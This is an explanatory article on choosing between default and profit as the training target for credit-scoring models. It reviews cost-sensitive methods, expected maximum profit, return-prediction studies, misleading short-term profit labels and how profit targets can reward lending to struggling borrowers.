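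A lender can apply these weights by duplicating the borrowers in the training data who would be most costly to misclassify, although the model may then overfit the copies. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2015) instead builds the costs into the algorithm. Each decision tree splits borrowers where doing so reduces the total cost most, and the model combines the votes of many trees. The paper measures the result by savings, the percentage by which the model cuts costs compared with approving everyone or declining everyone, whichever is cheaper.

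The researchers tested the method on five datasets covering credit scoring, card fraud, marketing and customers who leave a business. The abstract reports higher savings on all five, but the introduction reports better results on three and similar ones on the other two. The credit data came from old public competitions, so the savings depend partly on costs the researchers had to assume.

Weighting also distorts the predicted probabilities. If 5% of a group default and each default counts 8.7 times as much as a repayment, the prediction that minimises the weighted log loss is 31%. A bank would still need an ordinary default model to price loans and set money aside for losses.

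A lender may not need a separate cost for every loan just to compare models. Lombardo and colleagues propose a weighted accuracy that uses one average cost for each kind of mistake:

1 − (cost of the model's mistakes) / (cost if every decision were wrong)

One study found that weighted accuracy ranks models much as the true total cost does in almost all the scenarios it examined, including ones where costs varied between cases. In an example with the study's numbers, 20 of 100 applicants would default, declining a good payer costs 1 unit, and approving a defaulter costs 9. Approving everyone costs 180 units, while a model that catches 15 defaulters but declines 30 good payers costs 75. The model has lower ordinary accuracy than approving everyone (65% against 80%) but higher weighted accuracy (71% against 31%).

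But declining everyone would cost only 80 units, so by Correa Bahnsen and colleagues' measure, the model saves just 6%. A lender that looked only at the 71% figure could easily overrate the model.

Cost-sensitive training can also produce simple scorecards. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) builds one with whole-number points, such as one point for having at least eight open loans and credit lines. Its credit example illustrates the method on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers but does not measure a lender's gain. The label is still whether a borrower becomes seriously delinquent within two years.

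### Choosing a model by expected maximum profit

Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, keep the default label but choose the model and the cut-off by profit. They compare each cut-off with lending to everyone. The gain, as a share of the money requested, is

λπ₀F₀ − ROI × π₁F₁

π₀ and π₁ are the shares of applicants who would default and repay. F₀ and F₁ are the shares of each group that the cut-off rejects. λ is the fraction of a loan that the lender loses after a default, and ROI is the return on a repaid loan.

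Suppose 20% of applicants would default, ROI is 26%, and a cut-off rejects 40% of the defaulters and 5% of the good payers. If λ is 0.6, rejecting those defaulters saves 4.8% of the money requested and rejecting those good payers forgoes 1.04%, for a net gain of about 3.8%. If λ is only 0.1, the cut-off produces a net loss of 0.24%, and the lender should reject fewer people.

The expected maximum profit (EMP) is the average gain from using the best cut-off for each possible λ, the fraction of a loan lost when the borrower defaults. Verbraken and colleagues assume that some defaulters eventually repay everything, some repay nothing, and the rest repay amounts spread evenly in between. In their example, four artificial models all have an AUC of 0.65, but one has more than twice the EMP of another.

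The lender has to set its cut-off before it knows λ, so the EMP is an upper bound on the profit it can expect. A lender with one cut-off for everybody maximises expected profit by using the average λ, because the profit formula is linear in λ. Verbraken and colleagues instead average the best rejection rates for different values of λ, which can lead to a different cut-off.

They tested the measure on loans that a government organisation made to very small businesses between 1997 and 2007. There were 37,492 loans to new borrowers, of whom 31% defaulted, and 103,466 to returning borrowers, of whom 20% did. These are the total profits on the fifth of the loans they set aside for testing:

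| Model and borrowers | Lend to everyone | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by AUC | Chosen by EMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, new | €671,712 | €718,304 | €719,754 | €764,680 |
| Neural network, returning | €3,375,666 | €3,751,123 | €3,662,233 | €3,781,266 |
| Logistic regression, new | €671,712 | €691,468 | €691,468 | €691,485 |
| Logistic regression, returning | €3,375,666 | €3,648,778 | €3,528,172 | €3,687,437 |

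EMP gave the highest profit every time, but its lead over the next-best choice was as large as 6% and as small as €17. The 6% gain seems to come from the cut-off, because selecting by AUC and by EMP led to the same neural-network settings for new borrowers. With logistic regression, all the differences come from the cut-off, because there were no settings to tune. These results are better evidence for choosing the cut-off carefully than for choosing a different model.

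The choice of λ also matters. When Verbraken and colleagues replaced their estimated distribution of losses with a standard theoretical one, profit fell by as much as 10%, more than EMP had gained over the next-best method. Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *e-Profits*, object that EMP assumes fixed figures for the whole population, so they estimate a retention rate for each customer. Their measure is for predicting which customers will leave a business, but a lender that depends on repeat borrowers faces a similar problem.

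### Predicting the return itself

Finlay gained almost nothing in an earlier experiment by optimising business measures that were still based on counts of good and bad payers. In his 2010 study, however, models of continuous financial outcomes outperformed models of default, and scorecards optimised directly for profit outperformed those that minimised squared error.

Finlay (2006), in *Towards profitability. A utility approach to the credit scoring problem*, found that models of customer worth were poor at separating good payers from bad, but much better than default models at ranking customers by financial worth. A lender that judged such a model by its Gini coefficient for default might therefore reject it for the wrong reason.

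The 2010 data came from a large British catalogue retailer that gave interest-free credit, with profit measured as net revenue minus bad debt. Such a retailer earns its money by selling goods, while a bank earns interest on the loan itself. Default may therefore be a worse proxy for the retailer's profit than for a bank's, so a bank shouldn't expect the same gain.

Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto tried the idea on their Lending Club data. They fitted models to 26,971 loans from 2008–2011 and used each model to pick the best 100 of 13,930 loans from the first half of 2012. The 100 loans with the lowest predicted risk of default returned 5.98% a year on average. When they picked loans by predicted return instead, the average was 8.57% with a decision tree and 11.92% with a regression.

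This apparently large gain comes from only 100 loans, less than 1% of the test sample. One more early default, with a return of −80%, would lower the regression's average by almost a percentage point. One of the tree's rules is stronger evidence because it covered 17% of the test loans, about 2,400. It selected people with incomes above $65,000 and one or two recent credit inquiries who weren't borrowing for a small business. Their loans returned 5.98%, compared with 3.92% for the whole sample.

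No investor could have used these models at the time. The loans ran for at least 36 months, so nobody knew the final returns on loans from December 2011 until the end of 2014, long after the test loans were issued. The comparison may still be fair, because the default model was also trained on later outcomes, but an investor in 2012 would have had to train either model on much older loans.

The regressions also captured little about individual borrowers. An ordinary regression on all the variables explained 1.5% of the variation in returns. When the researchers replaced each return with its rank, the regression explained 49.8%, but the interest rate alone explained 49.1%. A score based on these ranks would mostly favour high-interest loans.

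### Predicting default first, then the return

Wang and Ni trained one model to predict default, then used its prediction as an extra input to a second model that predicted the annualised return. They trained both models on 786,726 Lending Club loans and compared this two-stage method with a one-stage return model on another 337,169.

The 50 loans that the two-stage method ranked highest had an average annualised return of 13%, compared with 9% for the one-stage method's top 50. Six loans in each group defaulted. The two-stage method's loans were much riskier by Lending Club's grades, with 30 in grade F compared with ten for the one-stage method.

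This is weak evidence that default predictions help. The researchers tuned both methods on the same loans they used for the final test, and 50 loans are a tiny share of the sample. The default model also used the same borrower data as the return model, so it added no new information. They didn't test a default model on its own, so the experiment can't show whether predicting returns is better than predicting default.

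All the profit comparisons so far use past loans. Finlay used records from particular lenders, as did Verbraken and colleagues, while the Lending Club studies and the credit tests by Correa Bahnsen and colleagues used old public datasets. None used a profit model to make live lending decisions, so they can't show how borrowers, staff or competitors would respond to one.

### Why profit is hard to learn from

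Average profit can hide rare, large losses. Suppose one loan portfolio earns $100 per loan every year, while another earns $150 per loan in nine years out of ten and loses $350 per loan in the tenth. Both average $100. But a lender with five years of data has a 59% chance of having seen no bad year, in which case the second portfolio looks 50% more profitable. A lender that can't survive a loss of $350 per loan should prefer the first portfolio even if it knows the true averages.

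The choice of average matters too. In Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto's sample, the mean return was 3.92% but the median was 11.22%, because most borrowers repaid and a minority caused heavy losses. The median rose as the grades got worse, although the mean return in grade G, the worst, was negative. A model trained to predict the median would therefore favour the riskiest grades. A score based on ranks has a similar weakness, because it ignores the size of the worst losses.

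Recorded profit also depends on the interest rates the lender charged. Lending Club's small-business loans lost money, so a return model would learn to avoid them. Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto point out that these loans might be profitable at a higher rate. The model can't learn this from the records if the lender never charged more.

Competitors also affect the records, because a lender sees returns only from people who accept its offers. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted. These were lower than the actual returns, because the lender would have kept more of the low-risk borrowers it was losing to competitors.

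A lender can learn how its terms affect profit by varying them at random. *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* (2026) simulates a card issuer that raises each customer's limit by 0%, 10% or 25%, with equal probability, and records the profit. The paper then combines a profit model fitted to these records with a separate model of default risk. Because the borrowers are simulated and the recoveries and interest are assumed, the study illustrates the method but does not estimate what a real issuer would earn.

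Even lenders with good records have to decide how to measure profit. Sánchez Barrios, Andreeva and Ansell (2017), in *Enhancing Profit Measures of Customer's Profitability in Revolving Retail Credit*, compare cumulative and average measures of both profit and return. *Monetary and relative scorecards to assess profits in consumer revolving credit* divides cumulative profit by outstanding debt. A customer who brings in $300 on a $6,000 debt is worth more in dollars than one who brings in $120 on a $1,000 debt, but less per dollar owed (5% against 12%). Profit per dollar owed makes more sense as a measure for a lender that is short of money to lend.

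Costs are also hard to assign. Palaisti leaves out each industry's funding, operating and capital costs because only the bank would have the data. In the version with different credit spreads, Palaisti calls the result a measure of credit compensation, not bank profitability. This is sensible, since a spread may include payment for risks other than the expected loss.

### When 12-month profit misleads

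A lender that doesn't want to wait for final returns may train on profits in the first 12 months. Suppose it makes 100 three-year loans of $10,000 to each of two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the first year | $80,000 | $150,000 |
| Losses in the first year | $8,000 (1 default) | $32,000 (4 defaults) |
| **12-month profit** | **$72,000** | **$118,000** |
| Income in years 2 and 3 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
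| Losses in years 2 and 3 | $10,000 (2 defaults) | $150,000 (30 defaults) |
| **Final profit** | **$132,000** | **$68,000** |

The 12-month profit label ranks Group 2, which pays higher interest, first, but Group 1 earns the lender almost twice as much in the end. A 12-month default label would have ranked Group 1 first.

Twelve-month profit is a misspecified label, and a Goodhart effect can make it worse. If the lender pays managers based on this profit, they could replace a $100 annual charge with a $300 upfront fee. Each loan's first-year profit would rise by $200, although a borrower who stayed for three years would pay the same total.

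*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) found a conflict between short-term and long-term results at a British high-cost lender. The lender assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random and judged the examiners by a short-term outcome. Because some examiners approved more people than others, the researchers could estimate the profit on borderline applicants, whose approval depended on which examiner they got.

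The lender's preferred measure, long-run profit, indicated that the examiners were biased against immigrants and older people. Borderline applicants in those groups were more profitable in the long run than other borderline applicants, so the examiners were holding them to a higher standard. The short-term measure showed no evidence of bias. Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias to the examiners' incentives, which worked against applicants who were short of cash.

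They also calculated that a decision rule based on machine-learning predictions of long-run profit could raise profits and eliminate the bias. This is some of the best evidence for a profit target, because it comes from a real lender and uses that lender's own measure of profit. But it only supports targeting long-run profit, since a model trained on the short-term outcome could have reproduced the examiners' mistake.

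### Profit from borrowers in trouble

Training on profit can also reward a lender for keeping borrowers in difficulty. Suppose two card customers each pay $600 in interest, and one also pays eight late fees of $30. Unless the late payer defaults or costs more to serve, that customer's profit label is $240 higher. The same people may produce both the fees and the losses. Serrano-Cinca and Gutiérrez-Nieto cite a study by Stewart in which the cardholders most likely to be written off were also more likely to spend on their cards and to pay interest and fees.

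The conflict can extend to the design of the loan. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) compares a pawnshop's usual contract with one that requires structured payments. It uses the borrower's financial cost per loan and the chance that the borrower returns to estimate the lender's profit. Estimated profit was lower under the structured contract for every time horizon and discount rate tested. A lender that chose contracts by this measure would keep the usual one, even if structured payments suited its customers better.

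Lenders face a similar temptation in pricing. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* notes that a profit-maximising lender might charge more to people it expects to accept a high price. A default model isn't trained to identify these people, but a profit model may do so without anyone intending it, for instance if customers with few alternatives have historically paid more for the same risk.

Excluding late fees from the profit label would remove the most obvious reward for lending to borrowers who struggle to repay, but the label would still include the interest on their debts. A lender that wants to avoid profiting from such debts needs to predict or limit hardship separately.

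### Using several targets, with limits

One way to address these problems is to predict default, the loss after a default, early repayment and revenue separately, then combine the predictions in the decision rule. If market interest rates rise, the lender can update the revenue figures without retraining its default model. If profits fall, it can see which prediction was wrong, whereas a single profit score would show only that the total had changed.

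Separate models must account for correlation between the outcomes they predict. If the customers who borrow most are also the most likely to default, multiplying the average balance by the average default rate will understate the loss. Suppose half of the customers owe $1,000 and have a 2% risk of default, and half owe $9,000 and have a 10% risk. If nothing is recovered, multiplying the averages of $5,000 and 6% gives an expected loss of $300 per customer, but the correct figure is $460.

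A lender can add training targets and still leave out outcomes that matter. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) simulates a lending agent with several possible objectives. The agent earns interest on repaid loans and loses the principal on defaults. Applicants become wealthier only by repaying, but in this part of the model a default leaves them no worse off. An agent that learned from these outcomes wouldn't account for the harm a default does to the borrower.

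Lenders also have to decide how much of one goal they would give up for another. With a weighted sum, enough profit can outweigh any harm, but a hard limit prevents this. Suppose a lender can absorb a loss of only $2 million. It should choose a policy that has an expected profit of $1 million and would lose $1.4 million in a recession over one that has an expected profit of $1.2 million but would lose $3 million. It could also refuse any loan whose instalments exceed a set share of the borrower's income, however profitable it looks.

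*Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) found that neither profit nor its measure of unfairness consistently rose or fell as the cut-off changed. A lender might therefore find a cut-off that reduces unfairness and still leaves an acceptable profit.

A limit on default risk also sets a floor under expected income. If a lender accepts only people with at least a probability q of repaying, is owed M on each of m loans and recovers a share ρ after a default, *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* shows that its expected income is at least

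mM[ρ + q(1 − ρ)]

If a lender advances $10 million across 1,000 loans, with $11,500 due on each, a 40% recovery rate and a minimum repayment probability of 90%, it can expect to collect at least $10.81 million, which is more than it lent. But this minimum applies to the average outcome and assumes that the probabilities are right, so a recession could still push income below it.

A lender's staff can game limits too, for instance by rescheduling loans just before they would count as defaults. The lender should therefore check a limit against figures that staff can't easily change, such as the cash borrowers eventually repay.

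### Longer windows and regular reviews

A longer performance window would have correctly ranked the two groups in the 12-month example, but it would have required older training data. A lender can instead use completed loans to measure how 12-month profit related to final profit, then adjust the 12-month profit on newer loans accordingly. In the example, Group 2 earned $1,180 per loan in the first year but only $680 by the end, so the lender could subtract $500 from the first-year profit on similar new loans.

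That correction is also a proxy. If managers start charging fees earlier, first-year profit will rise but final profit won't, so $500 will be too little to subtract. The lender should repeat the comparison every year on the most recently finished loans, and whenever it changes its fees, loan terms or collection policy.

A scheduled review should cover the choice of target as well as the model's accuracy. The lender can rank score bands by the target and by final profit, and check whether the rankings match. It should also compare the bands on goals the target leaves out, such as losses in a bad year and borrowers' hardship. Before looking at the results, the lender should decide how large a discrepancy would justify a new target, so that a team whose bonuses depend on the old one can't easily explain the discrepancy away.
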